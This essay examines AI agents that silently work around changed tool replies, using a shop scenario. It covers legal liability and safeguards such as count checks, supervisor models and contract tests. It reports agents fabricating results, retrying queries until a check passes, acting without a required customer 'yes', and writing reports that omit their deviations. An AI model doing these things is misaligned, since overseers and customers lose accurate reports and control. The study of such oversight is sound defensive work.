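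Notes can also lose the reasoning behind them. Agents often summarise old records to save space, and Du describes how repeated summaries drop rare details. A note that began as "The service returned an unlisted word, `available`, and I assumed it meant in stock" could shrink to "`available` means in stock". In the next conversation, the agent would treat an assumption as a fact. If a developer copies the short version into the agent's permanent instructions, it may outlast the memory it came from.

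A false note can also keep the agent from discovering the mistake. In Du's example, an agent concludes that a service always returns errors with a certain parameter. It avoids the parameter from then on, so it never sees the call succeed. The shop's agent might stop using the branch filter after one afternoon of errors and search every branch for months. An ordinary program would go back to normal as soon as the service recovered.

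These mistakes accumulate. Suppose an agent interprets each change correctly 95% of the time, nobody checks its notes, and its mistakes are independent. After ten changes, the chance that all ten notes are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A customer's question may depend on only one or two of the notes, so most answers would still be correct, which makes the wrong notes harder to find.

Du describes a partial safeguard that requires an agent to cite specific past events for each lesson it stores. For example, a note that a service is unreliable might have to cite three failures. Those failures may not be typical, but staff can check them. If each note also included the date and a hash of the tool description it was based on, the system could detect a changed description and mark the note as out of date before the agent used it again.

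### How long a small error stays hidden

Without detailed records, the shop's staff could still watch the totals. Suppose 2% of replies to customers normally say that an item is sold out, and the agent's misreading raises this to 3%. The share also varies by chance. In a sample of n replies, its standard error, a measure of that variation, is √(0.02 × 0.98 / n). Staff who want few false alarms might set the alarm at three standard errors above normal. The rise of one percentage point reaches that level when

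3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / n) = 0.01

n = 9 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² = 1,764

At 100 replies a day, that takes 18 days. Even then, the chance of an alarm is only about 50%, because the observed share is as likely to fall below 3% as above it. A 90% chance requires about 4,100 replies, or 41 days. By then the agent will have wrongly turned away about 41 customers, whereas a strict client would have stopped on the first call after the rename.

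The calculation overstates how well the alarm works because it assumes that the true share of sold-out items never changes. A busy weekend could cause a false alarm, and a large delivery could hide the agent's errors.

Larger errors are much easier to detect. In Pan's story, "out of stock" replies rose from 2% to 11%. With 100 replies a day and the same rule, the alarm level would be 6.2%, so the alarm would probably have gone off on the first day. If the rise was as sudden as the rename, the error lasted six weeks because nobody was watching that number.

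An overall success rate can also hide a broken tool. In the story of the renamed search field, the tool failed every time, but this lowered the overall success rate by only about one percentage point, which looked like noise. The essay recommends counting failures separately for each tool and each type of error, and raising an alarm when retries for one of them have not succeeded for an hour. If a tool normally works 95% of the time and its failures are independent, three failures in a row happen by chance about once in 8,000 sets of three calls. Separate counts therefore reveal the fault within minutes on a busy service.

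Totals cannot reveal a workaround that gives the right answer. If the agent always reads `available` correctly, the share of "sold out" replies stays at 2%, and staff never learn about the rename from it. But if the log keeps the raw replies, staff can count the status words that are not in the old schema. That count would rise from zero to about 98 on the first day, whether or not the agent had understood the words.

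## Who answers for a silent workaround

Logs matter most when somebody has suffered a loss and wants compensation. Suppose the shop has opened a branch in Dublin, and its assistant can now place orders as well as answer questions. A customer asks for a travel kettle to use at home.

The supplier makes one version of the kettle for 230 volts and another for 120. Its order service has an optional `voltage` field. For years, an order without that field meant 230 volts, and the confirmation contained the word `eu`. The supplier then changes the default to 120 volts, and the confirmation now contains `world`, the supplier's name for its 120-volt export model. The agent leaves the field out as usual, takes `world` to mean that the kettle works everywhere, and tells the customer that it suits an Irish socket. It reports nothing to the staff. At 230 volts, the kettle draws about 3.7 times its intended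 power, or (230 ÷ 120)², and burns the customer's worktop.

A strict client with the old list of versions would have stopped at `world`, and the staff could have cancelled the order.

### The shop

The customer will probably turn to the shop first. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided a similar claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website had said that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

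Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

Rivers reached this result without examining why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, which suggests that the Dublin customer would not have to explain the agent's reasoning either. But the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the airline lost because it had not taken reasonable care. The shop could argue, as Air Canada could not, that it relied on a supplier that had changed a default, since the airline had the correct rule on its own website. However, the shop could have sent `voltage: 230` with every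 order, and it let an agent buy electrical goods without anyone checking unfamiliar replies.

The *Moffatt v. Air Canada* decision carries limited weight. The lawyer Sookman (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. In a message to fellow legal scholars, Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expects many similar cases.

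There are good reasons to let the customer claim from the shop, which chose the agent, earns money from it and is the only company the customer dealt with. A small shop may have bought the assistant ready-made and be unable to change how the model reads a reply, but that seems a better reason to let the shop recover its costs from others than to make the customer claim from them.

### The supplier, the harness and the model

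The supplier was the only company that knew about the change in advance. It could have protected every client by keeping the old default or warning its customers. In its defence, the confirmation gave the correct version, and the supplier could not have known how another company's agent would read `world`. If it had also announced the change clearly, most of the blame would seem to lie elsewhere.

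The harness received the raw confirmation before the model did. Its builder could have made it compare the confirmation with the old list of versions. That check requires no understanding of kettles and would be useful to thousands of other businesses. But the builder of a general-purpose harness doesn't know which words matter to a particular shop. The shop may never have supplied a list, or may have switched the check off because it interrupted too many conversations.

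The model's developer shaped its tendency to carry on. After the experiments of 2026, the developer would struggle to claim it didn't know that models accept doubtful data without comment. It is also the company furthest from the event, since it saw neither the supplier's documentation nor the shop's instructions. Many customers pay for this willingness to continue. Better training could reduce such errors everywhere, but the developer could not have guaranteed that this order would go right.

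### When the agent counts as a product

A customer claiming for physical damage may not need to prove that anybody was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault and treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

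A company that puts its own name on a product can count as its manufacturer. If the shop presents the assistant under its own brand, it might therefore be liable as the manufacturer, with the harness builder and the model developer as component makers. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the customer can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can seek a share from the others.

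Several of the obvious defences fail or have narrow limits:

| Defence | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| The supplier's change caused the damage | A third party's act does not reduce liability if the product was also defective |
| The agent worked correctly when it was released | No exemption if the defect comes from software still within the manufacturer's control |
| Nobody expected the agent to do this | A manufacturer stays liable if it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour |
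| Nobody could have discovered the defect | Valid only if the most advanced available knowledge would not have revealed it, though countries may restrict this defence |
| The website warned that the assistant makes mistakes | A warning does not make a defective product safe, and contracts cannot exclude liability to the injured person |
| The company supplied only the model | Valid if the defect came from the design of the whole product or from its manufacturer's instructions |
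| The customer ignored the voltage label | May reduce or remove liability if the customer was at fault |

The customer would still have to show that the assistant lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The European Parliament and Council also stated that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. If the assistant had only answered a question about voltage, the companies could argue that its answer was information. But it also placed the order, which weakens that argument.

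The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It leaves purely financial losses to other laws. It covers the burnt worktop, but would not cover Moffatt's fare or the inconvenience to customers wrongly told that a kettle was sold out. Most of the errors in the experiments on agents, such as wrong counts and incomplete lists, would not cause damage that the directive covers.

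### What silence does to a claim

A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage. Without the supplier's confirmation, the burnt worktop could have several explanations. The agent may have ordered the wrong kettle, the warehouse may have packed the wrong one, or the customer may have plugged in a kettle bought on holiday.

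An unreported workaround also makes harm look less foreseeable. In a negligence case, earlier incidents are often the best evidence that a company should have expected trouble. If the agent had already ordered forty wrong kettles without telling anyone, the shop could truthfully argue that it had received no warning. Published research on agents weakens this defence because it makes that kind of error foreseeable in general, though the shop could not have learned from it that this supplier was about to change this default.

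Courts have ways to help a claimant who lacks evidence, but these work better against a company that withholds records than against one that never made any. When Air Canada produced no evidence of the correct bereavement fare, Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 per flight, reasoning that the airline would have provided evidence of a different fare if it had any. It is harder for a court to draw that inference when the company never kept a log.

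The product directive partly closes this gap. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. A shop without logs has little to disclose, but the directive also includes a presumption for claimants who face excessive difficulties, such as having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. They need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut this presumption, and its best evidence would be a record of the raw reply. The harness builder, for instance, could produce a log showing that its check had flagged `world` and the shop had ignored the alert.

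The directive's explanatory text also supports presuming a defect when a product lacks logging that the law requires. Whether the law requires logging for an AI agent depends largely on whether the EU's AI Act classes the agent as high-risk.

### Logging and oversight in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The full text, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, sets minimum log contents, such as the times of use and the people who verified a match, only for certain biometric systems. Logs for other high-risk systems must cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system. A provider might log a success code and omit an unfamiliar word as irrelevant, but it would be hard to justify leaving out a workaround that endangers somebody.

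Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The product directive gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A company that keeps logs only for the minimum could therefore delete the decisive log before the person sues.

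The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closer to requiring that workarounds be visible. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", override its output and stop it. It is hard to see how they could do that if an agent turns every unfamiliar reply into an ordinary answer.

Article 26 then requires deployers to monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. An unreported workaround gives them no such reason, so the duty to suspend may never arise. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. A deployer needs a named reviewer, a defined trigger for intervention, a way to escalate problems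 and a record of abnormal behaviour. For an agent, one trigger could be an unlisted word in a reply.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Systems already in use by the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A supplier's new default does not change the agent's design, so it would probably not end the exemption.

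The shop's assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk even after those dates. One route into the high-risk category is performing a safety function, and the European Parliament and Council specified that systems meant only for user assistance, automation or convenience do not perform one. Taking orders for kettles is not among the listed high-risk uses either. The Dublin customer therefore gets no help from a missing log and would have to rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove.

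### Whether the shop has to pay for the kettle

The shop and the supplier may also disagree about the order itself, because nobody at the shop chose a 120-volt kettle. If both were American companies, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act would probably apply. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

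Section 14 of the Act allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew of it or reviewed the terms. The official comments describe a program as a tool and make its user generally responsible for the results, so the shop has probably bought the kettle. The drafters assumed in 1999 that programs would stay within preset limits, but they foresaw software that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts room to interpret the definition accordingly.

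Section 10 covers errors, and the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* is one state's enacted version. Someone who mistakenly orders ten kettles from a company's program can undo the order if the program gave them no chance to correct the mistake. To do so, the buyer must report the error promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them. According to the comments, this protection covers only errors made by people. A customer whose own shopping agent orders ten kettles by mistake would have to rely on the general law of mistake, so delegating a purchase to an agent can mean losing this protection.

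Another rule in Section 10 lets two parties agree on a procedure for detecting changes or errors in their messages. If only one party follows the procedure, it can avoid the consequences of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. This gives companies a reason to agree on checks in advance. But the rule concerns errors in transmission, so it may not help with a changed default. The order and the confirmation both arrived exactly as sent, and only the meaning of the missing field had changed. Comparing the messages would not expose the problem, just as it would not when someone approves a call under one version of a tool and another version executes it.

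### What the customer left to the agent

Some workarounds are part of the service. If the customer had asked for any travel kettle under 40 euros that works in Ireland, the agent could have replaced a sold-out model with a similar one, because the customer would have left the choice of model to the agent. Ordering a 120-volt kettle is an unauthorised substitution, because the customer had made clear where the kettle would be used. The models tested by Li and colleagues also made an unauthorised substitution when they searched for `used` cars after being asked for certified ones.

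The boundary is often unclear because people leave most of their requirements unstated. A workable test is whether the customer would have objected if told beforehand. Few people would mind an agent reading `available` as `in_stock` when the two mean the same thing, but a customer in Leeds would object to being offered a kettle in Bristol, even if nobody had written a rule about branches.

It also matters who gave the permission. The shop may have chosen a setting that lets the agent interpret unfamiliar replies. The harness builder could rely on that choice in a dispute with the shop, but the customer never agreed to it.

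A customer can accept workarounds and still expect to be told about them. A human agent generally has to tell the client about facts that matter to the task. Under the American Act, a program is only a tool and cannot owe anyone this duty, so a contract or statute would have to place it on the company that runs the program. If the AI agent describes a substitution before placing the order, the customer can accept or refuse it, which avoids the difficult question of how much discretion the agent had.

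### A duty to stop or a duty to report

A legal duty to stop at every unexpected reply would have saved the worktop, but it would also remove much of the reason for using an agent. Kraishan's agents, for example, could not have recovered from a rejected parameter name. When the stock service renamed `in_stock`, the shop would have lost 98 of every 100 answers until someone updated the list. Companies facing such interruptions might return to ordinary programs, or tell their agents to treat fewer things as unexpected.

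A duty to report is much less burdensome, because the agent can keep working and the staff need only one note when a new word first appears, not one for every customer. But a report may come too late for the first people affected. If the shop sells five travel kettles a day and somebody reads the note the next morning, about five customers would receive the wrong version, compared with 210 over six weeks of silence. Five dangerous kettles are still too many. The agent should have to ask before it acts when a mistake could injure someone or the action cannot be undone, and the delay is justified. For a question about stock, a report is enough.

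Reports also affect liability. Once the staff have read that the agent took `world` to mean 230 volts, the shop can no longer claim it didn't know if it lets the orders continue. Negligence law therefore gives a company some reason to prefer an agent that reports little. Liability without fault largely removes that reason for physical damage, but the EU directive does not cover purely financial losses, which are probably the more common result of a misread reply.

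## Checks that stop an agent or make it report

A company that wants its agent to stop or report needs a way to detect wrong replies. Checking a reply's form catches an unlisted word such as `world`, but not a well-formed reply with the wrong content. Such replies caused the most fabrication in the experiments with agents, and a strict client would have accepted them too. To catch them, the code around the model has to get information that the reply does not contain.

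### A sum that has to add up

SilentGuard, the safeguard that Dip and colleagues built, sends the service extra requests. Suppose the shop's agent asks the stock service how many kettles are at the Leeds branch. Whatever the true number, the kettles in Leeds and the kettles elsewhere must add up to all the kettles:

count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)

Here A means "is a kettle" and B means "is in Leeds". A service that applies both filters might return 30 kettles for Leeds, 90 for everywhere else and 120 in total. The reply passes because 30 + 90 = 120. If the service ignores the branch filter, it returns 120 each time, and the reply fails because 120 + 120 does not equal 120. The harness can detect this error without having the right answer. If a request has several filters, the harness repeats the test for each one.

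Other exact checks apply to filtered lists, where every record must match the filter and none may appear twice. If changing the filter value never changes the number of records, the service is probably ignoring the filter. If the service publishes its parameters, the harness can check each request before sending it and reject any that uses an unlisted parameter name.

SilentGuard also learns weaker rules from earlier replies, such as that a price has always been positive. A rule that has held for n replies gets an estimated false-alarm rate of 1/(n + 2), and an exact check gets a rate of zero. When a reply fails a check, the harness sends the request once more and then acts as follows:

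1. If the new reply passes every check, the harness releases it to the agent.
2. If it fails a check with a false-alarm rate of 1% or less, the harness withholds the value.
3. If it fails only less reliable checks, the harness releases it with a warning.

A learned rule would need at least 98 clean replies to justify withholding a count, and none in the tests had more than 52, so the harness withheld counts only when an exact check failed and gave a warning when a learned one did. An agent whose count is withheld may try another query or say that it cannot determine the number. If it reports an unverified number anyway, the harness rejects the answer up to two times, then itself answers that the number cannot be determined.

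### Why a warning was not enough

Dip and colleagues tested SilentGuard on a catalogue of 400 invented records. In each of 36 tasks, an agent had to report how many records matched two or three conditions, and the catalogue returned only a number. They made the catalogue fail in six ways, such as ignoring the last condition or treating "and" as "or". Each fault recurred on every call, so repeating a query did not help. The table gives averages for seven models with downloadable weights.

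| What the harness did | Wrong answers when a fault was present |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% |
| Allowed the agent to abstain, without evidence of a fault | 73.3% |
| Blocked replies that a second model found suspect, without the extra counts | 70.8% |
| Warned the agent that the count check had failed | 70.1% |
| Gave the warning and allowed the agent to abstain | 18.2% |
| Blocked replies that a second model found suspect, with the extra counts | 6.1% |
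| Withheld the value (SilentGuard) | 1.7% |

Without the extra counts, neither review by a second model nor permission to abstain made much difference, because nothing else showed the error. The extra counts alone hardly helped either. When the second model saw them, it flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but if the harness passed this on only as advice, the agents still reported the suspect number in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

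The warning worked far better on average when agents were allowed to abstain, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. With SilentGuard, it was no higher than 4% for any model. The agents did notice the warnings, since their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. A user who reads one of those answers learns of the problem, so the 70.1% figure overstates how many of these failures were silent.

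Hiding the failed count also matters. In one variant, the harness rejected unverified answers but left the failed count visible. Many agents then tried other queries until one passed the check, and reported its count, which was wrong. In this variant, 8.8% of answers were wrong for the seven models and 33.9% for three frontier models, all versions of GPT-5.6.

With no safeguard, the frontier models answered wrongly in 70.2% of faulty runs, and SilentGuard reduced this to 0.5%. A plain warning cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but it didn't help GPT-5.6 Luna, whose rate went from 59.0% to 63.2%. When the team told the three models to run the check themselves, only 4.5% of their answers were wrong, but their accuracy on tasks without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused most of those tasks.

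The team wrote down 39 predictions before the planned runs and reports that 26 came true, which makes selective reporting less likely. The frontier runs are weaker evidence because the team added them later without predictions, and because Genentech, which hosted most of them, does not allow the release of its logs.

### What withholding costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by not answering. It lowered the share of correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4% when a fault was present, and left it at 84.9% on tasks without a fault. If a quarter of tasks involve a fault, SilentGuard answers 67% of all tasks and gets 3.3% of those answers wrong, while an unguarded agent answers 90% and gets 24.6% wrong. In 1,000 tasks, the shop would lose roughly 30 correct answers and avoid about 200 wrong ones. SilentGuard's extra requests also lengthened runs with a fault from about 9 to 19 seconds.

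Blind retry, a cruder method that sends every request twice and uses the second reply, works better than SilentGuard on brief faults. On ToolMaze tasks where only the first call failed, agents completed 60.4% with blind retry and 47.6% with SilentGuard. But blind retry did not help with the catalogue's lasting faults, and it repeated bookings, payments and messages 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

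Dip and colleagues also tested a repair that lets the harness work out a missing count another way. On the faults it was designed for, the repair produced the correct count 57.3% of the time. They then ran the harness without a model on 216 tasks with six new kinds of fault. The repair gave 102 wrong answers and marked 49 of them as verified, while SilentGuard gave 53 wrong answers, all from faults that leave the sum intact.

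The check also passes when a field changes meaning. If `in_stock` starts to include goods still at the supplier, the items in stock and the items not in stock still add up to all items. The check can fail even when the count is right. If some kettles have no branch recorded, the service may leave them out of both partial counts, which will then add up to less than the total.

Many calls allow no exact check. In the documentation of 13 public services, 61 of 84 operations allowed one, including every search, but only 5 of the 16 single-item lookups did. The shop's usual question, whether a particular kettle is in stock, requires a single-item lookup.

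The results were more encouraging on nine real research databases, where the agents had documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard cut the downloadable models' wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised their correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of this improvement came from checking filter names against the published list, probably because the rejection message listed the valid names and the agents could correct their requests. A harness can therefore reject invalid filter names that a service would accept, as long as its copy of the list is current. The list did not help when the documentation gave the wrong date format for a valid filter. In that test, 20.0% of answers with SilentGuard were wrong and only 2.9% were correct.

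### A second model as supervisor

Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor to steer the agent to a correct answer. Once a tool returns an error, a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step. It can give the agent up to five instructions per run, such as to stop repeating a call that will never succeed.

When the agent submits its answer, ordinary code recalculates any sum, average or count from the rows the agent retrieved. It also checks whether the main figures in the answer appear in any tool's output. An answer must pass both checks before the second model judges whether it addresses the original question. An agent that fails a check may revise its answer once. Kaynar and colleagues settled on this order after an early version only asked the second model whether an answer was fabricated. That version vetoed 118 answers, including 46 wrong ones and 39 correct ones.

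In runs with a fault, the monitor raised the rate of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 10.8%. The rate of correct answers rose most for the two Llama models, by at least 20 percentage points each. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell by 5.7 points, while the fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points. Some of the improvement may come from the supervisor's advice on the task itself, because the supervisor was stronger than any of the agents. Supervision added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, compared with the agent's own 11 steps.

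When tools returned shortened data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of these 324 runs, the monitor never acted because no error triggered it. The check on the final answer does not help much either, since a total calculated from half a sales table matches the rows the agent received.

Advice achieved little with the catalogue but had some effect in the study by Kaynar and colleagues, perhaps because the tasks differed. Their tasks all had a second route to the answer, so an agent told to look elsewhere could succeed. In the catalogue, the fault recurred on every call, and usually the best an agent could do was abstain.

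### Contract tests, pinned versions and hashes

Other checks look for changes in the interface itself, ideally before an agent encounters them. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) mentions two established kinds. Pact runs contract tests between a client and a service before a new version goes live. OpenAPI-diff compares two versions of an interface's published description, so it can detect only changes the owner has documented.

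Gupta's program stores an approved contract for each tool and compares every call with it. The contract covers the schema, the tool's name and version, the permissions it requires, and whether its action is destructive. In a set of 45 invented cases, schema validation alone caught 8 of the 35 unsafe calls. The full program caught all 35 and blocked none of the 10 safe ones. This result shows that the program works as designed, but not how many real changes it would catch. The program compares declarations, so it cannot detect undeclared changes in a service's behaviour.

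Developers can also pin a tool's definition by keeping their own copy. Vercel's *generate static ai sdk tools from mcp servers* describes a program that saves the definitions with the developer's code and changes them only after somebody reviews an update. This prevents a provider from adding new instructions to a description unnoticed. But the calls still go to the live server, so after a rename the agent still uses the old definition, much like the agents that had a wrong filter name for the research databases.

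A hash detects changes only in the text it covers. An example in the documentation of FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, hashes a tool's identifier and input schema. With this hash, the shop would notice if a service renamed `query` to `search_query`, but not if it added `available` to the output schema or rewrote the tool's description. The signed definitions that Bhatt and colleagues propose cover more of the text, but the code behind an unchanged definition can still change, as Kim and Kang showed.

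According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), the MCP registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so its data cannot show that a tool has started to behave differently. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed the registry's descriptions for 89 days and found that re-checking servers based on their past changes misses too much. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text approved and re-checking all servers regularly.

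### Questions with known answers

To detect a change of meaning, somebody has to compare what the service does now with what it did before. tianpan.co's *Tool Behavior Drift* (2026) recommends choosing 10 to 50 requests per tool with stable, known answers and repeating them on a schedule. The shop could ask the owner of the stock service to keep a test product that is permanently on order. If its status ever changed to `in_stock`, the meaning of that status would have changed.

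If a change affects a fraction f of requests, checking m randomly chosen requests will reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. If it affects one request in twenty, checking 10 requests would reveal it about 40% of the time, and checking 50 would reveal it about 92% of the time.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this on real tools in *ProbeID*. They recorded replies from 59 tools on 16 MCP servers and repeated the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their replies even though the team had pinned their versions. Three were weather tools with legitimate new content. Another three worded their error messages differently after a reinstallation because one of their components had no fixed version. The seventh recommends pages of Amazon's technical documentation, and by day 55 its replies bore no resemblance to the originals. Pinning a tool's version therefore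 does not guarantee stable behaviour, though few of these changes would necessarily mislead an agent.

The team also gave an agent 16 tasks in which some tools were look-alikes that returned altered values. The agent received wrong values in 15 tasks, yet the benchmark scored all 16 as successful. When the harness compared each tool with its recorded replies beforehand, the agent received wrong values in 9 tasks. The remaining errors came from two tools whose recorded requests did not trigger the altered behaviour. A full check could take 512 requests per tool, and if the check refuses a legitimate update, the tool needs new recordings.

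| Check | New status word in replies | Rewritten tool description | New meaning behind the same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's copy of the old schema | Detects it at the first reply | No | No |
| Contract test | Detects it when somebody runs the test | No | Only if the test includes a known answer |
| Version number | Only if the owner changes the number | Only if the owner changes the number | Only if the owner changes the number |
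| Hash of the whole definition | Only if the owner updates the definition | Yes | No |
| Repeated requests with known answers | Yes, if a reply includes the word | No | Yes, if a request reaches the change |

### When to stop and when to adapt

Detecting a change does not settle what the agent should do about it. The unlisted word `available` proves that the interface has changed, but not that the agent will misread it. One possible rule is to adapt only if

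p × C < S

where p is the chance that the workaround gives a wrong result that nobody detects, C is the cost of that result, and S is the cost of stopping. The figures in the following illustration are invented.

In the first case, a customer asks about a kettle, and the service returns `available`. In the second, the agent pays a supplier 2,000 euros, and the payment service returns `accepted` instead of the usual `paid`. If the agent interprets this as a failure, it may pay again.

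| | Stock question | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an undetected wrong result (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Cost of a wrong result (C) | €4 | €2,000 |
| Expected cost of adapting (p × C) | €0.08 | €40 |
| Cost of stopping (S) | €1 | €10 |
| Decision | Adapt | Stop |

Nobody knows p exactly, but the decision often does not require an exact value. Adapting is the better choice for the stock question as long as p is below 25%, and for the payment only if p is below 0.5%. In the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, agents fabricated in 6% to 15% of runs after an explicit error. At those rates, the agent should still answer the stock question but stop before paying again. When the data was shortened, agents fabricated in 38% of runs, which would justify stopping even for the stock question if the harness could detect the fault.

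Dip and colleagues calculated a similar threshold from their results. For the faults that the count check covers, withholding answers was better than no safeguard if the harm from a wrong count was more than about 0.2 times the benefit of a correct one. For lists with unfamiliar faults, the threshold was 1.9, because withholding lost many more correct answers.

Applying the rule to one reply at a time can mislead, because an agent that misreads a new word may keep misreading it. Suppose 98 replies a day contain `available`, and there is a 2% chance that the agent has misread it. If nobody notices for six weeks, the expected cost is 0.02 × 98 × 42 × €4, or about €329. Stopping for one day while staff update the list costs 98 × €1, or €98. Adapting silently therefore costs more than stopping, even though it looked cheaper for each reply. If the agent adapts and reports, and staff check its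 reading the next day, the expected cost falls to about €8 plus a few minutes of their time.

For payments, the shop should enforce the rule in code. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested airline agents whose instructions required an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. Simulated customers told the agent to stop asking and proceed. The agent then went ahead without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 tasks with gpt-4.1. In the first series with Claude Haiku, the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks in which this happened.

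When code withheld the booking tools until the customer had said yes, no such change occurred, and the success rates did not differ significantly. The code checked only for the word "yes", so it would also have accepted "yes, but not that one". With cooperative customers, Claude Haiku followed the rule without enforcement. An instruction in the prompt may therefore work in ordinary tests and fail when a customer is impatient.

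### Whether anyone reads the reports

Adapting and reporting was the best course for the stock question, but only if the report mentions the workaround and somebody reads it. Agents' own summaries can't be relied on to mention it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 real sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven.

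That figure makes the reports look worse than they are. A good summary leaves out routine steps, and the method matches each statement to at most one action, so "I updated six files" counts as reporting only one action. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. This finding matters more for workarounds than the figure does, because an agent that switches to another route after an error has departed from its plan.

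*Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes short summaries that link every item to the recorded steps behind it and separate the agent's claims from what the tools returned. The shop could use the same format for its notes to staff.

Most evidence about readers comes from programmers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants found plain lists of an agent's actions cumbersome to check. A display designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

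People pay even less attention to requests for approval. Only 3 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read such requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of the incidents. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing users whether they can undo an action and asking for extra confirmation when they can't.

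None of these studies tested notes about changed interfaces. Such a note does not interrupt anyone's task, so staff have less reason to click it away, but it is also easier to ignore.

The shop can also make each workaround temporary, following RFC 9413's advice to plan for its removal. The harness might send one note to a named member of staff and let the agent read `available` as `in_stock` for two working days. If that person confirms the reading, the harness adds the word to its list. If nobody responds, the harness stops accepting the word, and the shop gets the error that a strict client would have produced on the first day.
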